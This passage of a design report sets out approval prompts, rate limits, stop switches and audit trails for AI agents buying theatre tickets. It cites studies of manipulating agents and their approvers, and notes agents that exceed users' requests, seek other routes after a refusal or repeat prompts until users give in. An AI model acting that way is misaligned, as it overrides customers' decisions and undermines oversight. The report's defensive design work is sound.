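| The inputs, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

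The volunteers clearly made better decisions with more information. The benefit of stating the consequence is less certain, because its estimated effect compared with the log ranged from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Even with the best prompt, the volunteers approved about a quarter of the unsafe actions. People probably look less carefully in ordinary use because unsafe actions are much rarer there.

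The other study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), tested whether people do better by setting rules in advance. In it, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who were asked to approve each action blocked 59.6 per cent of these seven. Those who first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and private data blocked only about 40 per cent.

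The rules failed mainly because they postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions the assistant asked about. They reported feeling as much in control as the other groups. Yan later recruited extra participants only for the group with rules, which makes the comparison between groups slightly less reliable, but participants' preference for "ask" doesn't depend on that comparison.

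People blocked actions far more often in Yan's study than in Anthropic's. Yan's study had only 18 prompts, written in everyday language, and more than a third of them concerned something the user hadn't requested. All three conditions encourage careful reading. The ticket shop can control the first two, so it should use plain wording and few prompts.

Watching the agent work isn't a dependable substitute for approval. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that people overseeing agents on manipulative web pages could focus too narrowly and had more to keep in mind. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), one participant complained that users could check an agent's answer only by following the path it had taken. For example, a customer who only follows the agent to one ticket seller won't notice that another is cheaper.

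### Who should draw the prompt

The site, the browser or the agent's provider could each show the prompt. They know different things, and each has ways to distort it.

| Who draws it | What it knows best | How it could mislead the customer | Whether the others can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Price, fees, seats and refund terms | Hide a fee or make refusal harder | The browser and agent can read the prompt, but can't see what the server will charge |
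| Browser | The site's real address and the form or tool call about to run | Leave out a detail, or warn less often about its maker's own agent | The site and an outside provider usually can't see the prompt |
| Agent's provider | The customer's instructions | Repeat the agent's mistaken or manipulated description | The site can't see the prompt, and the browser often can't either |

The provider's approval prompt is the weakest if the agent writes the text. An agent that has confused the matinee with the evening show will describe the matinee as "your Saturday tickets", which hides the mistake. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested this problem with 15 language models acting as approvers. The models caught 30 per cent of attacks when they read the agent's description and 98 per cent when trusted software produced the text from the action itself. They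 also refused 16 per cent of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material.

A browser can show an approval prompt outside the page, where the site can't restyle or cover it. For *The Verifiable Action Card*, Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) built a browser that reads the recipient, amount and destination from the pending action and checks them again just before it acts. Across 24 test scenarios, attacks succeeded 68 to 100 per cent of the time without this system, depending on the model, and never with it. With the system, the agent still completed 78 per cent of legitimate tasks.

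Neither experiment used human approvers. They show that an accurate prompt gives a careful reader the right facts, but not that people will read it. The browser may also lack some of those facts. For example, if the page sends the server only an order number, the browser can't work out which seats the order covers or what they cost.

The shop should supply the order details in a fixed format, and the browser should display them beside the customer's instruction to the agent. Until browsers offer this, the shop can show the details on its own confirmation page and ask for a passkey that needs the customer's fingerprint. The fingerprint check stops an agent from confirming the order alone, though a dishonest shop could still display one price and charge another.

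### WebMCP's unfinished request for user input

WebMCP doesn't yet settle who should ask the user for approval. The April 2026 draft from the Web Machine Learning Community Group included a function called requestUserInteraction(), which a tool such as buy_tickets could call partway through a task. The page would then show the customer a dialog, and the tool would continue once it had the answer. But the draft's instructions for browsers consisted only of "TODO: fill this out", so it didn't specify how a browser should make sure that a person had answered.

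In June, one of the draft's editors proposed a replacement. bwalderman (2026), in *Replace requestUserInteraction with requestUserInput*, described three modes:

- "interactive", in which the site's page asks the customer
- "form", in which the agent's software displays questions from the site and returns the answers
- "url", in which the customer opens a separate web address for a sensitive step such as payment

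W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026) records an agreement on 11 June to specify the interactive mode first and keep discussing the form and url modes. The form mode would suit an agent that runs on a distant server, where the customer can't see the page, but the agent's software could read whatever the customer typed. The url mode avoids this by sending the customer somewhere the agent isn't operating. Farolino also pointed out that a browser doesn't always know that an agent is controlling it.

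The editors also favoured removing the part of the draft containing the unfinished function until they had a proper replacement. On 1 September, Google (2026) still referred developers to requestUserInteraction() and said consent management between the parties was under discussion. The ticket shop shouldn't rely on either function yet.

Each party can assume that another will ask the customer for approval. The shop can mark buy_tickets as consequential and leave the prompt to the agent or browser. Google (2026) advises agent developers to confirm actions with users, and to assume that a tool changes something unless its description or annotations clearly state otherwise. But if an agent's developer expects the shop to show a prompt, the customer may not get one. If both ask, the customer has to approve the same order twice.

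Unclear tool names make this worse. *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* (Huang, 2025) gives the example of a tool called "finalizeCart", a name that could mean either showing the basket or completing the purchase. If an agent calls it for a user who only wanted to see the basket, and it completes the purchase, the site and the agent's provider can blame each other. The site can avoid this dispute by making its server refuse any order that lacks an approval, regardless of who was supposed to ask for it.

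### One ticket purchase, three ways

Suppose a customer asks for "two seats for Saturday, under £80". The agent calls search_events 27 times, hold_seats twice because the customer dislikes the first pair, and buy_tickets once. The shop could require approval for all 30 calls, ask once before payment, or rely on the £80 limit alone.

| | 30 prompts | One prompt before payment | £80 limit without a prompt |
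|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's time | About 4 to 8 minutes | About half a minute | None during the purchase |
| The order costs £95 | The customer has to notice | The customer has to notice | The server refuses it |
| The agent picks a £76 matinee instead of the evening show | The error appears among routine requests | The prompt states the time | The order goes through |
| The customer is asleep | The agent can't start | The hold expires | The agent can buy |

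Yan's participants spent about 8 seconds on each prompt. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers took 16 seconds over a short description and 33 over a fuller one. At those speeds, a customer could spend most of a ten-minute hold answering thirty short prompts. Twenty-seven of them would be about searches that change nothing, and the customer would reach the one about payment after a long series of routine approvals.

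The best arrangement for an ordinary purchase is one prompt and a spending limit. The limit stops an expensive mistake even if the customer approves without reading, and the prompt lets the customer catch a mistake that costs less than £80. It could read:

```
Buy 2 tickets for £76.00?

You asked for:  "two seats for Saturday, under £80"
Show:           The Winter's Tale
When:           Saturday 12 December 2026, 7.30 pm (evening)
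Seats:          Stalls F12 and F13, next to each other
Price:          2 tickets at £35.00, plus £6.00 booking fee
Pay:            Tickets Example, with Visa ending 4417
Refunds:        Free for 30 minutes, then none

Your agent at agent.example chose these seats.
Nobody else can buy them until 6.42 pm.

[ Don't buy ]   [ Buy for £76.00 ]   [ I need more time ]
```

The buttons should have the same size and contrast, and none should be selected in advance. Choosing "Don't buy" has to end the attempt. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal, so an agent might otherwise try the checkout page. The server should cancel the pending order and reject any new order for that performance until the customer asks for one. The agent may suggest different seats, but it shouldn't keep sending prompts until the customer gives in. Kodathala and colleagues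 found no limit on repeated prompts in any of the seven agent systems where they could measure it.

A customer who wants to have an agent buy returned tickets overnight could choose to skip the approval prompt. The advance permission should then name the performance, the number of seats and the maximum price. The customer thus makes the decision in advance, whereas the broad rules in Yan's study return it to the customer later.

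### When the price or seat changes

An approval for one order must not work for another. Kodathala and colleagues were able to check eight agent systems for this flaw, and in four of them the agent's action could still change after the person had approved it. They take their remedy from European payment rules, which tie a payer's authentication code to the amount and the payee and make the code invalid if either changes.

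That isn't enough for a theatre. If the agent swaps the evening show for a matinee at the same price, the amount and payee stay the same. The shop therefore has to tie the approval to every detail that matters to the customer:

```
{
  "order": "q-88213",
  "seller": "tickets.example",
  "performance": "2026-12-12T19:30",
  "seats": ["F12", "F13"],
  "total_pence": 7600,
  "card": "ending 4417",
  "refund_minutes": 30,
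  "expires": "2026-12-05T18:42:00Z"
}
```

The server stores these details, calculates a hash of them and creates the prompt from the same record. When the customer approves, the server attaches the approval to that hash. Just before charging the card, it builds the record again from the current order and compares the hashes:

| What happens after approval | Result |
|---|---|
| The total rises from £76 to £78 | The approval lapses, even though £78 is under the limit |
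| Seat F13 becomes F14 | The approval lapses |
| The agent switches to the 2.30 pm performance | The approval lapses |
| The hold expires | The approval lapses |
| The agent sends the same order twice | The server charges once and returns the first receipt |

After a change, the new prompt should put the difference first, for example "The price has gone up by £2.00. Buy for £78.00?" Otherwise, a customer who sees an almost identical prompt might assume the first click didn't work. The shop can avoid most of these interruptions by fixing the price for as long as it holds the seats. It also has to compare the order with the approved details and accept it in one step, so that nothing changes in between. The approved details then become part of the audit trail.

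### Whether fewer prompts let mistakes through

One objection to a single prompt is that it gives the customer only one chance to notice an error. An agent might misread the request at the third search and, by the thirtieth call, have stopped considering the evening show. The prompt then shows only the final choice. Hossain and colleagues' results also suggest that some people will approve a wrong order whatever the prompt contains.

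More prompts wouldn't necessarily help. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who gets tired, and concludes that sending them too many decisions can make the system less safe. The shop can also protect customers in ways that don't depend on their attention.

If a customer wanted the evening show but sees "2.30 pm" in the confirmation email, a free cancellation period lets them get a refund, though they still miss the evening show if it has sold out in the meantime. A tout could also use the period to keep seats off sale by repeatedly buying and cancelling them, so the shop should limit free cancellations per account.

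Delays suit change_email better. The shop can wait 24 hours after the customer confirms a change, so the account's owner has time to see the warning at the old address and stop a thief. The delay will annoy a customer who has lost access to the old address, but a stolen account is worse.

The provider can also have a separate model compare each call with the customer's request. Anthropic's automated check caught many more dangerous commands than its human testers did, but an earlier version missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly counted the user as having agreed to it. A vague request such as "Get me something for Saturday" could cause the same error, so the customer should still approve purchases even with an automated check.

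### Prompts that disabled people can answer

People can't give consent through a prompt they can't read or operate. The shop's prompt needs properly labelled buttons that work with a keyboard, and a screen reader should announce the prompt when it appears. The heading should contain the action and the total, because a blind customer may hear the buttons before finding a price further down. WCAG already requires, at level AA, that people can reverse, check or confirm a financial transaction.

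The time limit needs particular care because someone using a screen reader, a switch device or a magnifier may take several times as long as other customers to read the order. WCAG's level A criterion on timing generally requires a site to let users turn off a limit, lengthen it to ten times the default, or extend it at least ten times. A site that chooses extensions must warn users and give them at least 20 seconds to respond with a simple action. The criterion makes exceptions for real-time events such as auctions and for limits that are essential to the activity.

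A shop would do better to grant extensions to seat holds than to argue that the time limit is essential because other customers are waiting. Ten extra periods would keep seats off sale for 110 minutes in total, but the shop's cap limits each account to four of the 1,000 seats. The "I need more time" button should extend both the hold and the approval prompt, since a longer prompt is useless if the seats have gone.

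The shop can't ensure that a browser's or provider's prompt is accessible. WebMCP's designers hadn't resolved this problem. The accessibility section of their April draft was blank, and the group didn't agree to request a formal accessibility review until 20 August, at W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026).

If disabled customers who depend on an agent answer the approval prompt by speaking to the agent, the shop has to trust it to pass on their answer correctly. But requiring a fingerprint or a click elsewhere may exclude these customers. The shop should therefore offer several ways to approve, such as a browser prompt that works with assistive software, a phone call or a narrow permission given in advance, and let customers choose one before the ten-minute hold begins.

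## Setting rate limits

An approval prompt protects the customer who reads it, but it doesn't help anyone else if agents overload the ticket shop's servers or hold all its seats. To prevent that, the shop needs rate limits, which cap how many requests or actions a client may make in a given period.

### What bots cost Wikimedia

In 2025 engineers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, noticed that much of their most expensive traffic didn't behave like traffic from a web browser. They reported in The Signpost (2025) that bots produced at least 65 per cent of the most expensive traffic but only about 35 per cent of page views. If people accounted for the rest of both, the average bot page view generated about three and a half times as much expensive traffic as the average human one.

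Scrapers are harder for Wikimedia to serve than human readers because of caching. Wikimedia explained in slides from July 2025 that requests from people are often answered by one of its five caching centres, which keep copies of popular pages. Bots open any address they find, so more of their requests reach the main data centres. Wikimedia can cope with a sudden surge of readers, such as the 2.8 million views of Jimmy Carter's page on one day in December 2024. IET's *AI scraper bots putting costly strain on Wikimedia infrastructure* reports that the bandwidth used for downloading images and videos had grown by 50 per cent since January 2024.

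The load was still "unsustainable" in March 2026, according to an announcement copied in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add support for new global API limits* (2026). About a third of the requests to Wikimedia's APIs, its interfaces for software, came from clients that didn't identify themselves. Wikimedia switched on the first of its new limits that month, a developer reported on the Wikitech-l mailing list (2026). It now allows 500 requests an hour from a client it knows only by IP address, 1,000 from a logged-out browser and 10,000 from a logged-in bot.

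### Why crawl-delay was a weak limit

Site owners have long tried to slow crawlers down by adding a line such as "Crawl-delay: 10" to robots.txt to request ten seconds between visits. RFC 9309 doesn't define this line, but it allows crawlers to interpret extra lines. Google doesn't support Crawl-delay, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Clarified Support For Robots.txt Fields With Tiny Change* (2024), but Anthropic does.

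Crawlers that support the Crawl-delay line in robots.txt may interpret it differently. Bing divides the day into windows of the requested length and opens at most one page in each, so a five-second delay allows up to 17,280 pages a day. It also counts each subdomain separately. Ctrl blog's *Explore some of the lesser-known robots.txt search directives* notes that other search engines don't explain whether the delay applies to each of their machines or to all of them combined. The Duke researchers found that bots complied better with a delay than with a ban, partly because many visited rarely anyway.

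Even full compliance wouldn't protect the ticket shop. Suppose it set a delay of ten seconds between requests, the figure in 40 per cent of the files in Ctrl blog's sample. 500 compliant agents would together send 50 requests a second and use all of the shop's capacity. A single agent that called hold_seats every ten seconds could keep 240 seats off sale. The delay is also the same however much work a request makes for the server, so an agent waits as long after fetching a small picture as after searching a whole season.

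### Sharing 50 requests a second

A token bucket is a better limit because the server enforces it. The server gives each client a bucket that holds up to B tokens and gains r tokens a second until it is full. Each request uses a token, and the server refuses requests when the bucket is empty. In any period of t seconds, a client can make at most B + rt requests. The server can also take more tokens for requests that need more work, for example five for a search and one for a cached page.

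The shop reserves 40 of its 50 requests a second for people and leaves 10 for agents. If 500 agents are active, an equal share is 10 ÷ 500 = 0.02 requests a second, or one every 50 seconds. That is very slow for an agent that needs 30 calls to buy two tickets, as in the earlier example. The burst allowance, B, makes a large difference, here with each call costing one token:

| Burst allowance | Waiting time for 30 calls | Requests if all 500 agents use their allowance at once | Time to serve them at 10 a second |
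|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 minutes 10 seconds | 500 | 50 seconds |
| 10 | 16 minutes 40 seconds | 5,000 | 8 minutes 20 seconds |
| 30 | None | 15,000 | 25 minutes |

An allowance of 30 lets an agent finish an ordinary purchase without waiting, and an agent that searches all day still averages one request every 50 seconds. The shop also needs a second bucket, shared by all agents, for when a popular show goes on sale and they all arrive together. This bucket holds 10 tokens and refills at 10 a second, so it lets through at most 20 agent requests in any one second and 10 a second over longer periods.

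The shop can also lend agents the capacity people aren't using, and take it back as soon as people need it. If people need only 15 of their 40 requests a second, agents can make 35 in total, so each of the 500 agents gets one request about every 14 seconds.

### Telling an agent to wait

When a bucket is empty, the server can answer with the status code 429, "Too Many Requests". *Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012) defined this code and let the server add a Retry-After header that states how long to wait. It left each site to decide how to identify clients and count requests.

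Many sites also send headers that describe their limits, but different sites use the same header names with different meanings. Polli, Martínez Ruiz and Miller (2026), in *RateLimit header fields for HTTP*, propose a standard pair. With them, the shop's refusal could look like this:

```
HTTP/1.1 429 Too Many Requests
Retry-After: 53
RateLimit-Policy: "agent";q=102;w=3600
RateLimit: "agent";r=0;t=50
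```

The policy line sets a maximum of 102 requests in an hour (3,600 seconds), which is the burst allowance of 30 plus 72 new tokens. The last line shows that no requests remain for the next 50 seconds. Retry-After takes precedence over the last line, and here the shop has added a randomly chosen three seconds to the Retry-After time, because agents that all came back at the same moment would overload the shop again.

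The proposal is still an IETF working group draft. Pardue (2026) reviewed one version in January, in *Early Review of draft-ietf-httpapi-ratelimit-headers-10*. The group published the next version on 23 May, and it expires on 24 November because IETF drafts lapse after six months unless somebody updates them. The draft has quota units for requests, bytes and simultaneous requests but not for seats, so the shop would have to state its seat limits in the tool's description and answers.

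All these headers are advisory. Chen and colleagues found no AI search service that acted on Retry-After in their tests, so the server has to keep refusing requests until the bucket refills. Sending refusals also uses resources, and Nottingham and Fielding suggest that a server under attack may be better off dropping the connection.

The shop should exempt robots.txt itself from the limit. Under RFC 9309, a 429 counts the same as "not found", so a crawler that received one when requesting robots.txt could proceed as if the shop had written no rules.

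### Limits on seats and spending

Request limits don't protect the seats. At ten requests a second, 250 of the 500 agents can lock all 1,000 seats in 25 seconds if each makes one call that locks four seats. None of these agents needs to be malicious, since "harm often emerges from scale rather than intent", as Marro and colleagues write.

The shop therefore has to limit seats held as well as requests. The average number of seats agents hold at once is the number they take per minute times the average number of minutes they keep each one. If honest agents take ten seats a minute and keep each for four minutes, they hold about 40 at a time. The shop could cap all agents together at 100 held seats, which leaves room for busy periods and keeps at least 900 seats free of agents' holds.

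A hall-wide cap on held seats doesn't protect small groups of seats. If a theatre has eight wheelchair spaces, two agents can hold them all, so those spaces need their own cap.

The shop should also limit how often an account can take new holds. Otherwise, an agent could renew the same four seats all day. Wikimedia has a similar limit on edits, separate from its limits on requests. Most of its projects allow logged-out users eight edits a minute.

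| Tool | Limit | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| search_events | A token bucket for each agent and one for all agents | The servers |
| hold_seats | Four seats at a time and three new holds an hour for each account, and 100 seats for all agents | Other customers' chance to buy |
| buy_tickets | One order per approval, and a daily total for each account | The customer's money |
| change_email | One pending change per account | Control of the account |

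The daily total matters when a customer uses several agents. Someone who gives three agents £80 each may think they are risking only £80, but could lose £240.

An attacker with 25 accounts can still fill the agents' cap and lock out honest agents. The attacker can also abuse the extensions meant for people who need more time, so the shop should watch for accounts that repeatedly hold seats without buying.

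### Whom to count

A limit also depends on what the shop treats as one client.

| Counted per | How someone can evade it | Whom it can hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Address | Send requests through many home internet connections | People who share an address, such as students at a university or users of agents that run on the same cloud service |
| Agent | Start more copies | A customer whose agent has a long task |
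| Provider | Register another domain | Users of a popular agent, who all share one allowance |
| User | Open more accounts | Someone who books for a school or a large family |

Counting requests by provider can be particularly unfair. Suppose five providers are allowed two requests a second each, and 400 of the 500 agents belong to one of them. Each of those 400 agents can make one request every 200 seconds. If the other four providers have 25 agents each, each of their agents can make one every 12.5 seconds. A provider's limit should therefore grow with the number of customers who have authorised its agents.

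heise online's *Wikipedia* reports that Wikimedia first counted some visits as human and later found that they came from bots built to evade its detection. The Wikimedia Foundation forbids operators to circumvent its limits and defines an operator as anyone who deploys software that calls its APIs, even if someone else wrote it. That definition makes it clear who is responsible, but the Foundation still has to identify the operator.

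The ticket shop should count seats and spending by account, because accounts are the hardest of the four to create in bulk if each one needs a verified phone number or card. It can count requests by agent when the agent has a delegated token, and by IP address when the shop has no other identifier. An agent that poses as a person avoids the cap on agents, but its account is still limited to four seats.

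Providers could help by announcing how much traffic to expect. The sample file from Guerreiro and colleagues declares that an agent slows down when it gets a 429 and sends 10 requests a second on average and 100 at most. Such an agent would use the ticket shop's whole allowance for agents at its average rate and twice the shop's total capacity at its peak. The format of both statements is still undecided in the draft.

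### A stop switch

Limits only slow a faulty agent down, so the shop also needs a way to stop it. Before running any call, the server should check three short lists:

- cancelled agents. If one customer's agent keeps choosing the matinee, staff cancel its token.
- blocked providers. If a new version from agent.example makes the same mistake for hundreds of customers, staff refuse all requests with that provider's signature.
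- suspended tools. If a bug stops holds from expiring, staff suspend hold_seats and the button on the page that runs the same code.

A new entry takes effect with the next request. The server should then release the blocked agent's unpaid seats and either finish or cancel any payment under way. It should send the agent a 403 ("Forbidden"), with a message telling the customer how to finish the booking by hand. A 429 would be wrong because it means the agent can try again later.

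The switch needs to work when nobody is in the office. For example, if agents hold 100 seats for 20 minutes and buy none, the server could refuse new holds from agents and alert someone. Staff should review every block soon afterwards, since blocking a provider by mistake shuts out all its users. The Wikimedia Foundation also reserves the right to temporarily slow or block individual bots, even those exempt from its ordinary limits.

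### Disabled customers and small developers

A blind customer who shops through an agent has to share the limit of ten requests a second with all other agents, although each request costs the shop no more than a sighted customer's. The limits are hardest on agents that use the ordinary pages. At one request every 50 seconds, the 23 steps that Steiner and colleagues measured for an average task would take more than 18 minutes, even if each step needed only one request. The burst allowance should therefore cover a complete booking through the ordinary pages, not only through the tools.

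The shop can also let any customer choose a larger allowance in their account settings, without having to prove a disability. Touts will choose it too, but they will do little damage as long as the seat limits hold. If 50 of the 500 agents got double the allowance, agents' traffic would rise from 10 to 11 requests a second.

The cap on seats that agents can reserve is a harder problem, because customers who depend on an agent can't switch to the page once the cap is reached. The shop should put refused agents in a queue, so that retrying faster gives no advantage, and let customers who depend on agents reserve by phone.

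Small developers have less time to adapt to new rules. When Wikimedia announced its limits, Sohom Datta complained on Wikitech-l that labels such as "low" and "high" were useless for deciding whether to spend the next week adding a new login method to hobby projects. Datta accepted the need to reduce bot traffic but objected to limits on volunteers, some of whom run bots that do essential moderation. Wikimedia published some of the exact numbers ten days later. It gives community-approved bots much higher limits.

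The ticket shop should publish its rate limits before it enforces them and offer a test version where developers can see how their agents respond to a refusal. Allocating requests per agent rather than per provider also helps, because a developer with three users then gets the same share per user as a large company.

### Charging money or requiring computation

The web has had a status code for charging, 402 ("Payment Required"), since 1992, but it was never widely used. Cloudflare's Pay per Crawl revives the idea. As Marro and colleagues describe it, a recognised crawler that requests a page receives a demand for payment unless it identifies itself and agrees to the fee, and a broker handles the money.

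Charging makes sense for companies that copy or check a site in bulk. Wikimedia directs commercial users to its Enterprise service and can give community and research projects free access. If the ticket shop charged a penny a search, the customer whose agent searches 27 times would pay 27p, while a comparison service that checked 300 performances every hour would pay £72 a day. The charge might cover the cost of serving the comparison service, but it could keep out a service that would show customers cheaper tickets elsewhere. The shop should therefore make ordinary searches free and base any bulk price on its actual costs.

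A refundable deposit on held seats costs a patient attacker almost nothing, but a customer without spare money can't pay it. A small fee after several unused holds would be fairer, although a disabled customer who ran out of time might have to pay it too.

The shop could instead require computational work by sending the visitor a puzzle. For example, the visitor might have to find a number that, when hashed with the shop's text, gives a result starting with 20 zero bits. This takes about a million attempts on average (2 to the power of 20), but the shop can check the answer with one. If an old phone makes 500,000 attempts a second, its owner waits about two seconds per request and uses some battery. A visitor using a server a hundred times faster waits about 0.02 seconds.

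Such puzzles therefore burden people with old devices the most. They also don't protect the seats, since that server needs only five seconds to solve the 250 puzzles required to lock the hall. They are sensible only as a temporary measure against a flood of unidentified searches, when the alternative is to turn those visitors away. Logged-in customers shouldn't have to solve them, because the shop can already limit their accounts.

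## Keeping an audit trail

Suppose a customer asked an agent for aisle seats and complains that it bought F12 and F13, in the middle of the row. The ticket shop replies that the customer approved those seats.

Both could be right. The agent may have dropped the request for an aisle seat, or the shop's seat map may have labelled F12 as one. The customer may have approved the order without checking where F12 was. Finding out requires an audit trail, a record that lets others establish who did what, when and on whose authority.

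### What to record

The fields follow from the questions an investigator would ask:

| Question | Fields |
|---|---|
| Which agent acted, and who runs it? | Agent, provider, result of the signature check |
| For whom? | User, under a pseudonym |
| What did the agent use? | Tool and version |
| What did the shop tell the agent the tool would do? | Description shown to the agent |
| What did the agent ask for? | Inputs |
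| What entitled it to ask? | Permission relied on |
| What did the customer see and answer? | Approval shown, approval given |
| What happened, and when? | Result, time |

The shop's record of the buy_tickets call from the earlier example could look like this:

```
{
  "transaction": "t-7Q4M9X2K",
  "time": "2026-12-05T18:37:09Z",
  "provider": "https://agent.example",
  "agent": "shopper 4.2",
  "signature": "verified",
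  "user": "u-93ab51",
  "tool": "buy_tickets",
  "tool_version": "2026-11-20",
  "description": "Buys held seats. Charges the card after approval.",
  "inputs": {
    "order": "q-88213",
    "user_request": "two seats for Saturday, under £80"
  },
  "permission": {
    "token": "d-3317", "scope": "buy_tickets", "max_total_gbp": 80
  },
  "approval": {
    "shown": {
      "seller": "tickets.example",
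      "performance": "2026-12-12T19:30",
      "seats": ["F12", "F13"],
      "total_pence": 7600,
      "card": "ending 4417",
      "refund_minutes": 30
    },
    "answer": "Buy for £76.00",
    "confirmed_by": "passkey",
    "time": "2026-12-05T18:36:58Z"
  },
  "result": {
    "status": "sold", "seats": ["F12", "F13"],
    "charged_pence": 7600, "receipt": "r-60418"
  },
  "previous_hash": "41d7..."
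}
```

The record lists both the seats the customer approved and the seats the shop sold, so an investigator can check whether they match. It also includes the tool's description as it stood that evening, because the shop may have reworded it since.

Some of these fields are more reliable than others. The shop checked the signature and the token itself, but it has only the agent's word for the version number and the customer's request. The recorded request doesn't include the aisle, which could mean that the customer never asked for it or that the agent left it out.

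### Why server logs aren't enough

Most web servers already keep a log, with a line or so for each request. The line for this purchase might be:

```
203.0.113.7 - - [05/Dec/2026:18:37:09 +0000] "POST /orders HTTP/1.1"
  201 512 "https://tickets.example/checkout" "Mozilla/5.0 ... Chrome/149.0"
```

This log entry gives an address, a time, a path, a status code and a browser name. It doesn't include the seats, the price or the approval, and it doesn't distinguish the customer from an agent in the customer's browser. The shop can add the missing details about the order, but it can't log a conversation in another company's app.

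Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, describe this as a general feature of agents. The company that runs an agent can generally see everything the agent does, while a website sees only what concerns its own service. No single log therefore settles the dispute:

| Party | What it holds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | The conversation with the agent, the confirmation email | The calls the agent made |
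| Agent's provider | The full instruction, what the agent read, the calls it chose | What the shop's server did with them |
| Shop | Calls, tool descriptions, permission, approval, result | The original instruction |
| Payment company | Amount, seller, proof that the customer authorised the payment | Usually the seats |

A shared transaction number connects these parts. The shop creates a random number when the agent first holds seats and includes it in its response. The provider saves the number with the customer's instructions, and the shop sends it to the payment company with the charge. Each purchase should get a new number, since a permanent one would let the companies link everything the customer buys.

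The provider can use the number to find the right conversation. If the customer's second message was "on the aisle, please" and the shop's answer to hold_seats correctly described F12 as a middle seat, the agent made the mistake. If the shop had called F12 an aisle seat, the shop would be at fault, even though its record of the sale would look the same.

Times are less dependable than numbers for matching entries across logs. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) lists inconsistent clocks among the technical problems of reconstructing what agents did. If the provider's clock were 90 seconds fast, its log would put the customer's approval at 18:38:28, more than a minute after the sale. The shop should number the steps of each transaction and record their times.

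An agent may also hand part of its task to other agents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests agent IDs that link these helpers to the agent that created them. Without such links, the shop might record three agents holding seats and not realise they were working for one customer.

### Signed approvals in AP2

The shop's record of an approval is weak evidence in a dispute with the customer, because the shop wrote it. A signature that the shop can't forge is stronger evidence. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides such signatures through mandates, which state what an agent may buy and how much it may pay. Google released the current version, 0.2, in April 2026 and has donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards.

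AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* has separate procedures for customers who are present at the purchase and those who aren't. If the ticket customer is present, the steps are:

1. The agent puts together the order. The shop signs a checkout document that lists the seats and the price.
2. The agent drafts a Checkout Mandate, which covers what the customer is buying, and a Payment Mandate, which covers the payment. Both contain the hash of the shop's signed checkout.
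3. A "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls, shows the details to the customer. If the customer agrees, it signs both mandates.
4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the company that holds the customer's payment details. That company checks it and returns a payment token.
5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the shop. The shop compares the mandate with the checkout it signed, then asks its payment processor to take the money.
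6. The shop and the processor each return a signed receipt that contains the hash of the mandate it answers.

A customer who will be away signs "open" mandates in advance, which set conditions such as permitted sellers, acceptable items and a maximum price. These mandates name the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them. When the agent finds a suitable order, it signs "closed" mandates for that order with its own key. The shop and the payment companies then check the closed mandates against the open ones.

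In a dispute, an investigator recomputes the hash of the checkout, confirms that both mandates contain it and matches each receipt to its mandate. The hash also serves as the transaction number. This is better than using a random number because any change to the order would produce a different hash.

AP2 would settle part of the dispute over the seats. A valid Checkout Mandate for F12 and F13 is strong evidence that the customer approved those seats, provided the trusted surface displayed them correctly. But the closed mandate has no field for the customer's original request, so it can't show whether the agent forgot that the customer wanted an aisle seat.

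Open mandates have a related weakness. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets "close to the main stage" for no more than $1,000. The standard conditions can express the price limit, but none covers a seat's position. The agent would have to turn that part of the request into a list of acceptable items, and it could get the list wrong. The specification does let developers define new conditions, and a seller who is unsure can ask the user to come back and confirm.

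Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, studied what happens when someone manipulates an agent before the signing. They catalogued 48 threats to AP2 and rated eight as high-risk in at least one kind of deployment. They demonstrated attacks covering all eight and concluded that valid signatures alone don't ensure that a purchase reflects what the user wanted. They built their own test system because no complete public deployment existed, so the results show that such attacks are possible, but not how often they happen.

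Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol mainly covers an earlier step. *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes how a merchant checks an agent's signed request to confirm that it comes from a Visa-approved agent. According to VentureBeat, the request indicates that the agent is there to get product details or make a purchase, and whether the customer already has an account with the merchant. It can also carry payment data. A shop could use the protocol alongside AP2, whose mandates record approval of particular orders.

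A single mandate or one shop's log can't show that an agent has exceeded a budget across several purchases. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a consumer who lets an agent spend $300 a month on groceries. Each purchase may look fine to the shop involved, even if the fourth breaks the limit. EMVCo (2026), the technical body behind many payment card standards, published a draft framework in September for a shared service where companies could register and look up what a consumer had authorised. That would make such limits easier to check, but the service would also hold a detailed history of people's shopping.

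### Detecting changes to the record

Someone at the shop could edit a record after a complaint arrives. Chained hashes make this detectable. Each record includes the hash of the one before it, so the records depend on each other. Here is a chain of three, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

| Record | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent holds F12 and F13 | none | 8c1e |
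| 2 | Customer approves F12 and F13 for £76 | 8c1e | 41d7 |
| 3 | Shop sells F12 and F13 for £76 | 41d7 | b905 |

Suppose the shop charged £86 by mistake, and an employee changes the approval in record 2 to £86 to cover it up. The hash of record 2 is now, say, e3a6. Record 3 still contains the old hash, 41d7, so anyone who checks the chain will see that the hashes don't match.

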